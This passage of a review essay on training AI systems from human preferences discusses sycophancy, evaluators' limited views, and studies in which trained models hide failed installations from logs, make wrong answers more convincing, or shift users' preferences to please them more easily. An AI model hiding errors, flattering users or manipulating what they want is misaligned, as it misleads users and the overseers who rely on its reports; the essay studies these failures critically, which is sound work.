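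| Relationships | Companionship, practice for difficult talks | Less tolerance for friction with people |
| Emotions | Comfort at any hour | Dependence, less resilience |
| Identity and agency | Confidence, room to explore | Less trust in one's own judgement |

Ratings reflect the benefits on the left but few of the risks on the right. The evidence for those risks varies widely in strength. For the risk to skills, the review cites a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose at first while their expertise gradually eroded. For the risk to society's shared knowledge, it relies on researchers' speculation. The review also reports long-term benefits, such as less chronic loneliness among companion app users who already have moderate social networks.

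Preference training probably did not cause everything in the last column. A doctor can lose a skill by delegating it to a tool that is always right and never flatters anyone. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that training is one cause among several. Their argument is most convincing for relationships and emotions, where the behaviour that earns a high rating, such as endless agreement, is also the suspected cause of the harm.

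They also warn that switching to long-term measures may not solve the problem. Designers of recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media, once optimised for clicks and likes. When clicks turned out to be a poor guide to people's interests, many platforms switched to long-term measures, mostly retention and continued engagement. These can reward addiction as readily as benefit. A user with a habit like the one in Parfit's drug example would score well on these measures. In Cheng's experiments, too, sycophancy made people more likely to return.

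Anderson and colleagues propose a narrower change. They accept immediate preference as a reasonable target for coding, summaries and search, but ask each provider to offer one optional mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. Users of that mode would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator who thinks with them, or a coach who challenges them.

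The paper proposes three sources of reward for training this mode, from easiest to hardest to obtain. Developers could score single replies for habits that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's view. They could train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. Or they could follow users over time and reward the conversations that led to less regret or more progress towards the user's goals. Developers would still have to show that the habits scored in the first method predict anything that matters, and the third method needs outcomes that arrive weeks later. The paper reports no model trained in any of these ways.

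### Who may overrule a preference?

A critic can reply that this is paternalistic. If people prefer a sycophantic chatbot, a company that trains it not to be sycophantic is deciding how they should live, which it has neither the authority nor the knowledge to do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a theory of what is good for people does not by itself permit anyone to force it on them. Someone can believe that flattery is bad for people and still think that adults may have as much of it as they like. A developer also can't avoid the decision by training on clicks, because a model that has learned to flatter influences its users too, as Cheng's participants showed.

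Freedom to choose may be worth something in itself. Harsanyi argued that people value free choice even when a stricter rule would lead to better results. In his notation, $W^*$ is the value of the best option, $W^{**}$ that of another option, and $V$ the value of having chosen freely. The second option is just as permissible whenever

$$W^{**} + V \geq W^*.$$

He was writing about how much morality may demand of people, but the formula also applies to an assistant's advice. If frank advice is worth 10 to a user and soothing advice 8, an assistant should impose the frank version only if the user's freedom to choose is worth less than 2. That freedom may easily be worth more when the advice is about a poem, but the gap between the options is far larger when it is about chest pain.

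Anderson and colleagues answer the charge by appealing to consent. Users would opt in, the assistant would give reasons when it disagreed, and users could overrule it or leave the mode. They admit that defaults and labels would still steer people. A further doubt is that in Ibrahim's last study, most people who tried all three styles picked the flattering one. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough, and that developers will mainly have to change the models.

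The two positions may conflict less than they seem to. Participants chose immediately after three exchanges about a personal problem. Someone who sets up an assistant while calm might well ask for a coach, but want a flatterer the next time they have an argument. Harsanyi's condition about state of mind favours the choice made while calm. Nobody in these studies chose in advance, so we don't know how many would ask for the coach.

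The other half of the objection, that welfare is harder to measure than preference, is true, and Ibrahim's results illustrate it. Users' mood after each session was better with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one, but their satisfaction with their social life was lower. Their general emotional well-being did not differ. This is an example of Hersch's problem of conflicting measures, and a developer cannot determine which measure to maximise by collecting more data. Follow-up surveys also raise privacy questions, and many users will not answer them.

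### The user's later judgement

A natural reply to both halves of the objection is to let users set the standard by asking them after a month whether the advice helped, rather than asking immediately which reply they like. The company doesn't impose its own idea of a good life, and the later question is no harder to ask than the immediate one. Developers can also train on these hindsight judgements. The approach fits Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy, since people usually know more afterwards and have often calmed down.

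However, knowing more does not necessarily improve people's judgement of an assistant's advice if the assistant has influenced that judgement. Someone who never apologised and lost a friend may feel no regret and rate the advice highly if the chatbot convinced them that the friend was at fault. Cheng's participants often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the three-week study, people rated the sycophantic version as more helpful throughout and showed no sign of starting to recognise the sycophancy. Three weeks may be too short, but these data provide no evidence that time alone removes the bias.

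A person also sees only what happened after the answer they received. The student who got the flattering answer and was then rejected can't tell whether a frank answer would have got her in, and she may blame the admissions office.

Random assignment solves part of this problem. A developer can give different users different versions of an assistant and later ask everyone about their lives, without mentioning the assistant. That is how Ibrahim's team found lower social satisfaction among people who liked their chatbot. The developer could also question the friend on the other side of the quarrel. But such an experiment compares whole assistants over weeks, needs hundreds of people to detect a difference of 0.19 points, and doesn't identify which of the thousands of replies given in that time should have received a lower reward.

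## Judgements made before the outcome is known

Developers reward a single reply based on a judgement of it, which people usually give before they know how things turned out. For example, someone rating a television recommendation doesn't have the television yet, and someone rating an AI agent's work on a server has read the log but not checked the server. The rating depends on what the person believes about the outcome, so an assistant can earn a higher reward by producing a better outcome or just by making the outcome seem better.

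### A failure that leaves no trace

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that needs them. The evaluator sees only the log. The agent loses 5 points if the CUDA installation fails. It can also run the installation in a way that keeps error messages out of the log, but it then loses 6 points for a failure, because the evaluator would mind the errors being hidden.

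If a log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have hidden a failure, or it may have stopped after the drivers and never tried CUDA, which carries no penalty. The last column of the table applies if the evaluator finds both equally likely.

| What the agent did | What the log shows about CUDA | True value | Value the evaluator expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed and left the error in the log | An error | −5 | −5 |
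| Failed and hid the error | Nothing | −6 | −3 |
| Never tried | Nothing | 0 | −3 |

The expected values take the place of the true ones in the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\hat G(o_A) - \hat G(o_B)\big), \qquad \hat G(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s).$$

Here $o$ is what the evaluator sees, $s$ is something that may really have happened, $G(s)$ is the true value of $s$, and $B(s \mid o)$ is the probability the evaluator gives to $s$ after seeing $o$. The evaluator picks the hidden failure over the reported one 88% of the time, since $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and even starting odds, the trained policy would report such a failure about one time in 500 million.

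More generally, let $p$ be the evaluator's suspicion that a silent log conceals a failure, and $r$ the extra cost of hiding one. Hiding pays whenever $p(5 + r) < 5$, or

$$p < \frac{5}{5+r}.$$

With $r = 1$, the evaluator would have to be more than 83% sure of a cover-up before honesty earned more reward than hiding errors. In a simulation by Lang and colleagues, trained policies switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly at the predicted threshold.

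### Inflated results and costly displays

Hiding the error is an example of what Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*. A policy inflates its results if, compared with some reference policy, it makes evaluators overestimate outcomes by more on average and looks better to them overall. *Overjustification* is the opposite fault. An overjustifying policy makes a good impression by reducing how much evaluators underestimate it, but it gets worse results than the reference policy.

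A very suspicious evaluator can cause overjustification in the same example. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent ought to stop after the drivers, but the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The evaluator then values stopping at −5.4. The agent gets a better evaluation by attempting the installation with full logging, even though the attempt will usually fail. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

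Their main theorem covers cases where what happened fully determines what evaluators see. If the policy RLHF selects in such a case is not truly optimal, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to an optimal policy that RLHF would not select. The same holds for direct preference optimisation.

The theorem assumes that evaluators don't know the policy they are judging. If they knew it exactly and reasoned perfectly, their estimates would be right on average and the incentive to mislead would disappear. This somewhat supports the hope that people will learn which assistants to distrust. But distrust also lowers the rating of an agent that stopped for a good reason.

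### Knowing what the evaluator saw

Developers could try to correct for the evaluator's limited view by looking for a reward function that, combined with what the evaluator believed, reproduces the recorded choices. Lang and colleagues tested this in four toy cases where they knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly. Standard RLHF led to the wrong action in all four, while the corrected version led to the right one in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck because their theory didn't guarantee it.

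The remaining failure occurs because a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. The evaluator's choices therefore reveal only an average value for the two kinds of success. A reward function can fit every choice while greatly overvaluing success with error messages switched off, provided it undervalues the other kind enough to keep the average the same. A policy trained on that reward function will hide errors even though the developer was right about the evaluator's beliefs, and more comparisons of the same logs would not help.

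Developers also rarely know what an evaluator believed. Lang and colleagues prove that, when no such ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values. But nobody reading a log assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events on a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest that people think instead in features, such as "the package works" or "the explanation is clear". An outcome's value is then the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the person cares about it.

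Modelling the evaluator's beliefs lets a developer credit approval to what the evaluator thought had happened. If a robot hand blocked the view and only seemed to grasp an object, the evaluator's approval would count in favour of grasping, not of blocking the view. This works only if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough. If evaluators always believe that a job is both finished and well documented, or neither, their ratings can't separate the value of finishing from the value of documentation. Lang and Forré propose using the internal representations of large AI models to approximate the features people use when judging behaviour, but they report no experiments.

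### Feedback after simulated consequences

Showing evaluators the outcome may be easier than working out what they believed about it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with simulated outcomes in *RLHS*. In their main setting, a customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks a shop's chatbot about three options. Only the chatbot has the full product data. A large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers and judged which of two shops' chatbots had served them better. The team collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task and used them to train smaller models as chatbots.

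One version of the judge gave its verdict straight after the conversation, and the other gave it after learning whether the product it had bought met the requirement. The team scored the customer's true utility as −1 for a product without the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price at which the customer could have met the requirement, divided by the price paid. The table gives averages for Llama 2 7B, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1.

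| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimisation | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed, yet they were almost perfectly satisfied when they left. In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest 8K television. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a \$1,010 set whose resolution the product data didn't specify, while the one trained with hindsight recommended a \$1,438 set with 8K resolution.

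Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop using fixed responses from two versions of Llama 3 8B. The participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, then rated the service again and decided whether to keep the item.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
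| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows that training a chatbot for immediate satisfaction made people hardly any more satisfied, even at first, and left them much worse off. Their first ratings of that chatbot did not correlate significantly with how well they had done.

The exercise took five minutes, the shoppers were assigned a requirement, and none of them spent their own money or used the product. The comparisons used in training came from a language model. To check them, the team compared the model's preferred shop with the majority choice of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and they matched in all ten. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but the human shoppers' results don't depend on this check.

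The method works because the chatbot's claims have no effect on the product data. Even when the simulator makes mistakes, the chatbot can't gain by encouraging them. When the team used the small chatbot's own underlying model as the simulator, average utility was still positive, at 0.12. A theorem in the paper also bounds the error that comes from looking only $N$ steps ahead. With a discount factor of $\gamma$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the error is at most

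$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma}.$$

When $\gamma = 0.9$, this is 9 with no hindsight, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. A simulation therefore has to cover many steps to catch slow harms, and the consequences of advice about a friendship are much harder to simulate than a television's resolution.

The chatbot could still mislead customers who learned only about the product they bought. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot trained with hindsight said only a \$950 model had them, although a \$770 model did too. The customer would have been content with the purchase, because the outcome didn't reveal the cheaper option. Showing judges the data for every option brought utility and satisfaction closer together in the simulations, but people seldom have that information in real life.

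### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training made a model's errors harder for human evaluators to spot. The evaluators had three minutes to judge answers to questions about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program. Training raised the evaluators' approval in all three experiments but barely changed how often the outputs were correct.

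| Task | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, with a general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The reading questions had two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so less effort doesn't explain the change.

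In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast doubt on what caused these results. They inspected the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were never given the text that the questions were about. The model in training was given only the opening of each text, and by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of these openings didn't contain the answer. Because the answer was usually missing and the reward model had no way to check for it, the model could only learn to sound right.

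The critics reran the experiment that used the general reward model, this time with a newer language model that could read the full text. They also gave the reward model the text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the texts again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the shortened texts don't fully explain the original result.

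The original team replied that they had limited the evaluators' information by design, because real evaluators often can't check a long source either. This is true of many evaluators, but the original paper didn't mention the restriction and presented its setup as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations, and they found that the programming task was cut less severely, with about a third of the problem descriptions incomplete. They don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. The human results still show that people find wrong answers more convincing after a model has trained on a reward that can't detect errors, but how much this happens in well-run RLHF is unknown.

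The rerun also shows that informing the annotators isn't enough if the reward model lacks the evidence they used, because the model can then learn only from the style of an answer.

### Whose preferences, before or after?

In the cases so far, the evaluator's values stayed fixed while their beliefs went wrong. An assistant can also change what people want, and then "satisfy the user's preferences" no longer specifies which preferences to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order a burger. If the assistant has meanwhile eased her worries about her health because that makes her easier to please, it isn't clear that her new preference should count.

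The paper extends the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning by letting the person's reward function change over time, partly because of what the AI does. It then compares eight ways of deciding whose preferences count.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | What it permits | What it forbids or gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment, for that moment | Making people easier to please later | Influence that costs more satisfaction than it brings |
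| Final reward | The person at the end, for everything | Any influence the person ends up endorsing | Earlier objections carry no weight |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, for everything | Pursuing first wishes even if they make the person miserable | Respect for a change of mind |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the AI | Influence that this person would favour | Helping people to better preferences than they would have reached alone |
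| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if their preferences develop as they would have without the AI | Pleasing people as they are | All influence, including teaching |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Quick influence, such as clickbait | Any plan that takes several steps, good or bad |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that somebody declares correct | Whatever that version favours | Whatever that version rejects |
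| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Actions that leave no version worse off than having no AI | Anything to which one version objects |

The example of Bob shows how these objectives differ. His AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob currently values seeing them at −100, but seeing them would turn him into a believer who values it at +100. Under real-time reward, the system loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so converting Bob yields a net gain by the third step. Under final reward, it yields a gain immediately. Initial reward protects Bob as long as training starts before his conversion. If training starts afterwards, the system will keep him a believer and bring him back if he loses interest.

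Initial reward can also go wrong without such bad luck. In an example the paper adapts from Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to become a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there permanently, even though he is unhappy.

Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives them more time to work. A very short one leaves out delayed harms, which is why clickbait scores well when a system is optimized only for the next click.

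ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal. Let $\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected value of policy $\pi$ by the standards of version $\theta$ of the person. A policy is acceptable only if

$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) \geq \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{inaction}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta,$$

and among acceptable policies, the system picks one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another. In Bob's case, the only acceptable policy is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues admit that this will often happen. For someone who has used an assistant every day for years, it is also hard to say what "doing nothing" would have led to.

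They argue that the mathematics alone can't identify the right objective. If the example involved running, which Bob dislikes until he is used to it, instead of conspiracy theories, the same numbers would describe a good coach. Even someone who knew exactly what each version of Bob wants would still have to judge which changes to his preferences are legitimate.

According to the paper, standard RLHF for language models resembles myopic reward, and also final reward because annotators judge a response after reading it. When a contractor compares two short answers, the time between "before" and "after" may be a minute of exposure to confident or flattering text. The gap is much larger when a developer trains on ratings from people who have used an assistant for months.

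### Better-informed and later judgements

Developers can give annotators fuller logs, source texts, checking tools and more time. How much this helps depends on the task. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators knew Python and could run the code, but the share of wrong programs they accepted still rose by 18 percentage points after the model was trained. The trained model's incorrect programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. Thorough checking costs more, so Lang and colleagues mention mixing a few expensive, fully informed judgements with many cheap ones.

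Another option is to ask the same users again after they have acted on the advice. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation and then checks for a later email on the same subject, such as a booking confirmation. When it finds one, it prompts them to say whether they would now rate the conversation differently. Eight people used the extension for two weeks, and it recorded 182 conversations. Users rated 71 of these a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating.

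| Quality rated | Ratings that changed | Went up | Went down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it wouldn't be significant after correcting for the five qualities tested. All 29 changes in clarity were decreases, but the published p-value is 0.068, which is what the test gives when only four people all change in the same direction. The tests therefore seem to compare people rather than conversations, which leaves at most eight data points.

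The one-sided pattern may also come partly from the scale. Raters who start with the highest score for clarity and the lowest for harmfulness can only lower the first score and raise the second, even if their second ratings differ at random. A control group that rated conversations twice, with no event in between, would show how much of the change is due to this.

The interviews are more informative than the ratings. One participant confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy after asking ChatGPT, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer applied. Another raised a rating after reading several papers on the subject. A third became more aware of the chatbot's habit of agreeing because of the repeated questions. These people learned something they couldn't have known when they gave their first rating.

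Such judgements are expensive. Participants received \$40 to \$100 each, which also paid for daily diaries, or between \$4.50 and \$11 for each conversation with two ratings. The system has to follow people's email and browsing, although it keeps browsing records on the user's own computer unless they agree to share them. It misses anything people ask on their phones. An email on the same subject doesn't show that the advice caused anything. Gebreegziabher and colleagues haven't trained a model on the second ratings.

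Delaying ratings can also make influencing users more rewarding, because a rating given weeks later is close to final reward. The hindsight in *RLHS* avoids this because the facts come from product data that the chatbot can't alter. The colleague who corrected the workplace policy was also independent of ChatGPT. Users who rely on one assistant for advice and then ask the same assistant how the advice turned out don't have that protection.

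## What else AI training could aim at

Training still targets people's preferences even if they are told more before they judge, or are asked later. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues, argues that preferences are the wrong target. They think an AI system should instead meet standards that suit its role, and that preferences are useful mainly as clues to those standards.

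### Four claims about preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the usual approach preferentism, a term from the philosophy of welfare. It is a cluster of four claims, and most work on AI alignment assumes at least two of them.

| Claim | Main objection | Proposed alternative |
|---|---|---|
| People act, more or less, to satisfy preferences that a utility or reward function can represent | People have limited time to think, and some of their values have no common scale | Model how people form preferences from their values |
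| Rational agents maximise expected utility, and AI systems should too | Rationality doesn't require it, and the theory is silent on which preferences are acceptable | Systems that are consistent within a task, or that reason about what to prefer |
| An AI system is aligned with a person if it satisfies that person's preferences | Preferences change, vary with context and may be harmful | The ideal of a good assistant |
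| An AI system is aligned with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences | The combined preferences may not match welfare or justice | Standards that the people affected agree on |

The claim about many people has a theorem behind it, which Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that the preferences of every person, and of the AI system, meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Suppose also that people share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers one option to another whenever everyone does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

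$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x).$$

The theorem doesn't supply the weights. If all of one person's utilities are multiplied by ten, they still represent the same preferences, but that person gets ten times the influence unless the weight changes. Harsanyi argued for equal weights, reasoning that an impartial judge should consider themselves equally likely to be anyone. But equal weights are meaningful only once everyone's utilities are on a common scale, and putting them on one takes a moral argument as well as data. The theorem also doesn't apply to people whose preferences are incomplete.

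### The reasons behind a choice

Philosophers call "better" a thin concept because it ranks things without describing them. "Honest", "kind" and "healthy" are thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people decide by first evaluating the options on several thick concepts and then weighing the results against each other as far as they can, but preference data records only the final decision.

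Suppose two annotators prefer a short answer about mortgages to a long one. One likes brevity, and the other noticed that the long answer gave the wrong interest rate. Their clicks are identical, but they may well disagree about the next pair if the short answer has the wrong rate and the long one has the right rate.

Enough comparisons in which length and accuracy vary separately would let a reward model distinguish people who chose an answer for its length from those who chose it for its accuracy, but a researcher has to think of varying them. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that the number of possible comparisons is infinite, so choosing which to collect already takes some idea of what people value. For example, a researcher who wants to find out whether someone cares about integrity has to know that telling an unkind truth is a good test of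 it.

### What would a good assistant do?

For a system with a narrow job, the appropriate standards are often familiar, such as the rules of the road for a self-driving car. For a general assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start from the ideal of a good human assistant. Such an assistant admits uncertainty about what the person wants. When a choice is hard, it informs the person without pretending to know the best option. It puts the person's values ahead of a passing request and won't harm others on the person's behalf.

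They concede that much of RLHF already works this way. Annotators who judge whether a response is helpful or harmless are applying a standard, even if engineers call the result a preference, so part of the dispute is about how to describe existing practice. But the wording of the question annotators are asked can also change their labels.

Suppose a user asks for the full text of a short story that is still in copyright. Response A reproduces the story, and response B summarises it and says where to buy or borrow it. The same 100 annotators answer two questions, with invented results:

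| Question | Choose A | Choose B | How often the trained policy gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which response do you prefer? | 80 | 20 | 99.9999% |
| Which response would a good assistant give? | 30 | 70 | 0.02% |

The last column assumes even starting odds and a penalty weight of 0.1. At least 50 annotators gave different answers to the two questions, but none of them necessarily made a mistake, since they could enjoy the story and also think that an assistant shouldn't copy it.

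Neither question gives the story's author a say. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might be able to overrule a majority of readers, and that judgements of harm might count for more when they come from the people most at risk. They draw on contractualism, a family of moral theories based on principles everyone could accept. People should find it easier to agree on a few limits than on a ranking of every possible outcome.

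When people don't agree, the paper proposes using the rules they *would* agree to. Someone then has to work out what those rules are, much as someone has to work out what a person would want if fully informed. The paper also notes that different groups can run their own systems when those systems barely affect outsiders.

### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues want developers to record values in a more structured form, which they call a thick model of value. They object that preference data mix values with habits, social pressure and addiction. Economists have tried to remove these distortions, for instance by counting only informed preferences, but they then have to decide which information and conditions count, and the preferences themselves don't provide an answer.

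A thick model restricts what can count as a value without listing the correct values. One restriction is to accept only criteria that are part of living well. This would include friendship but exclude getting rich as a means to something else. Another is to accept a new value only if it improves on an old one. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect, which includes both and explains when each should come first.

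This would change what developers collect. The paper describes a method by Klingefjord and colleagues in which a language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what they would pay attention to in choosing their words, such as whether the words are kind or supportive, and the answers are stored as criteria tied to that situation. A comparison would instead record which advice they favour, and an open question might prompt people to answer with slogans.

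Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Two people who both attend to kindness may want opposite answers, so a developer who knows the criterion still has to work out which response fits it. Edelman and colleagues also warn that in long dialogues it becomes hard to distinguish what users would have said unprompted from what they only accepted. Interviews conducted by a language model carry the same risk.

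*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues for an explicit theory of value. It reviews 94 papers on value alignment and finds that 79% never define or describe values, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% don't say whose values they mean. The sample ends in 2024 and consists of papers that cite four influential works, including those by Christiano's and Bai's teams. One would expect heavy use of preferences in this literature because it grew out of RLHF.

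Some of the counts are also less reliable than others. Pairs of reviewers agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, but only 52.8% of the time on whether its account of values was thin or thick. The finding that only 3% of the papers give a thick account is therefore unreliable.

Smart and colleagues recommend anthropology as a better starting point, since anthropologists study how values acquire meaning in particular communities and situations. A developer who followed this advice would record who the annotators are and what setting they have in mind, and would study shared practices as well as individual choices. The paper only outlines anthropological theories of value and doesn't explain how to turn the results of such study into a reward.

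### Constitutions and specifications

Developers have begun to write their standards down. Askell and Carlsmith say in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* that by helpfulness they don't mean "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". They want the model to consider what users ask for, why they want it, what they would take for granted, their right to make their own decisions, and their long-term wellbeing. Users' preferences are therefore one consideration among several. They also rule out encouraging people to rely on Claude in ways those people wouldn't endorse on reflection. For example, a programmer who wants working code may not want a lesson in how to write it, but someone who has said they want to learn probably does.

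Claude's constitution enters training largely through data that Claude itself produces. According to *Claude's new constitution*, the post that introduced it, Claude uses the constitution to write example conversations, write responses that fit its values, and rank possible responses. These rankings serve the same purpose as annotators' comparisons but are based on a written standard rather than personal taste. Speaking for himself in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) said that using such documents to create and grade training data is more important than giving them to the model as instructions.

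OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is written mainly for people. It sets out a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, and users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that nobody can override a small set of hard rules, such as the one against helping to build a bomb, but users can change many defaults. For example, a user who asks for a roast should generally get one, despite a default against abuse.

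OpenAI says that it trains its models to follow its specification and tests them against it, but the document deliberately leaves out how the models are trained, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reward is based on the specification. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released tests of how well models comply. OpenAI acknowledges that its models still fall short, partly because training can't cover every situation and partly because a model can learn to give the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

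The specification includes paired responses much like those that annotators see. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved response provides the plan, and the rejected one starts with ethical questions about the business. Annotators who dislike smoking might well have chosen the rejected response. An annotator's click records only a choice, but the specification also gives the principle that the example illustrates, so a reader who disagrees can see which principle to dispute.

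### Writing, interpreting and weighing the standards

These documents avoid some of the problems with comparisons, because nobody has to guess whether a written principle reflects a real opinion or a random click. But the people writing them so far are mostly company employees. Askell wrote most of Claude's constitution. OpenAI reports that dozens of its staff have contributed text and that public feedback has led to many changes. This process still falls short of having everyone affected negotiate the standards.

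The *Model Spec* also covers company interests, since one of the three goals at its start is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI says these goals aren't direct instructions to the model but should help settle ambiguous cases.

Another problem is that instructions can be interpreted in different ways. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. A model told to "be helpful" could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without the answers. Askell and Carlsmith mostly prefer good judgement to strict rules, though they say this makes behaviour less predictable. They also admit that their text is probably unclear or even contradictory in places.

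*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares the model's position to a judge's. A legal rule gets much of its meaning from the cases where courts have applied it, and when precedent supports several readings, judges turn to broader values. A labelled pair of responses can serve as a precedent. On this view, a constitution still needs comparisons to show what its words mean.

Rubrics make the weighing explicit without making it any easier. Suppose an AI judge scores two answers out of ten. Answer A gets 9 for accuracy and 5 for warmth, and answer B gets 6 and 9. If accuracy has weight $w$ and warmth has weight $1-w$, the totals are

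$$R_A = 5 + 4w, \qquad R_B = 9 - 3w.$$

A wins if $w$ is above $4/7$ (about 0.57). With a penalty weight of 0.1 and even starting odds, the trained policy gives A 88% of the time at $w = 0.6$ and less than 1% of the time at $w = 0.5$. The developer can at least see $w$ and defend it, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit hides the trade-off in the mix of annotators and comparisons.

Developers also rely on human opinion when they check the AI judge against people's ratings, as Bhattacharjee's and Liang's teams did. This check cannot detect errors that people and the judge share, such as mistaking confidence for accuracy. Training also pushes the policy towards whatever the judge overrates, as when Bhattacharjee's rubric for supportiveness increased inappropriate agreement.

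### The case for preference data

Comparisons are faster to collect than most other human evidence. An annotator can make one in minutes, whereas learning how advice turned out takes weeks. AI judgements are faster still, but they don't provide new information about what people think.

People can also recognise things that nobody has put into a rule. A reader can tell when a joke falls flat or an explanation is condescending without being able to define either. Some of OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem with the flattering GPT-4o update that the company's formal tests had missed, although ordinary users seemed to like the update.

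A constitution also gives great influence to a few authors, while preference data let thousands of people affect the result without having to write a principle or win an argument. This is a strong reason to use preference data if the annotators resemble the users and know what their answers are for, but a much weaker one if they are contractors guessing what their employer wants.

Finally, training on comparisons has worked. It gave Stiennon's team summaries that most people preferred to human-written ones. A critic may object that this result again measures success by preference. The rerun by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll is less open to that objection because the model's answers also became more accurate.

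The critics accept much of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single reward is reasonable for bounded tasks in which people readily trade one value against another, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or checking maths homework. They object to using one for an assistant that helps with every part of someone's life.

### Preferences as evidence

The remaining role for preferences is as evidence, which a developer weighs with whatever else is known. How much a vote should count then depends on how well the voters can judge the matter. If $v$ is the vote and $c$ is a separate check, and the two err independently, then

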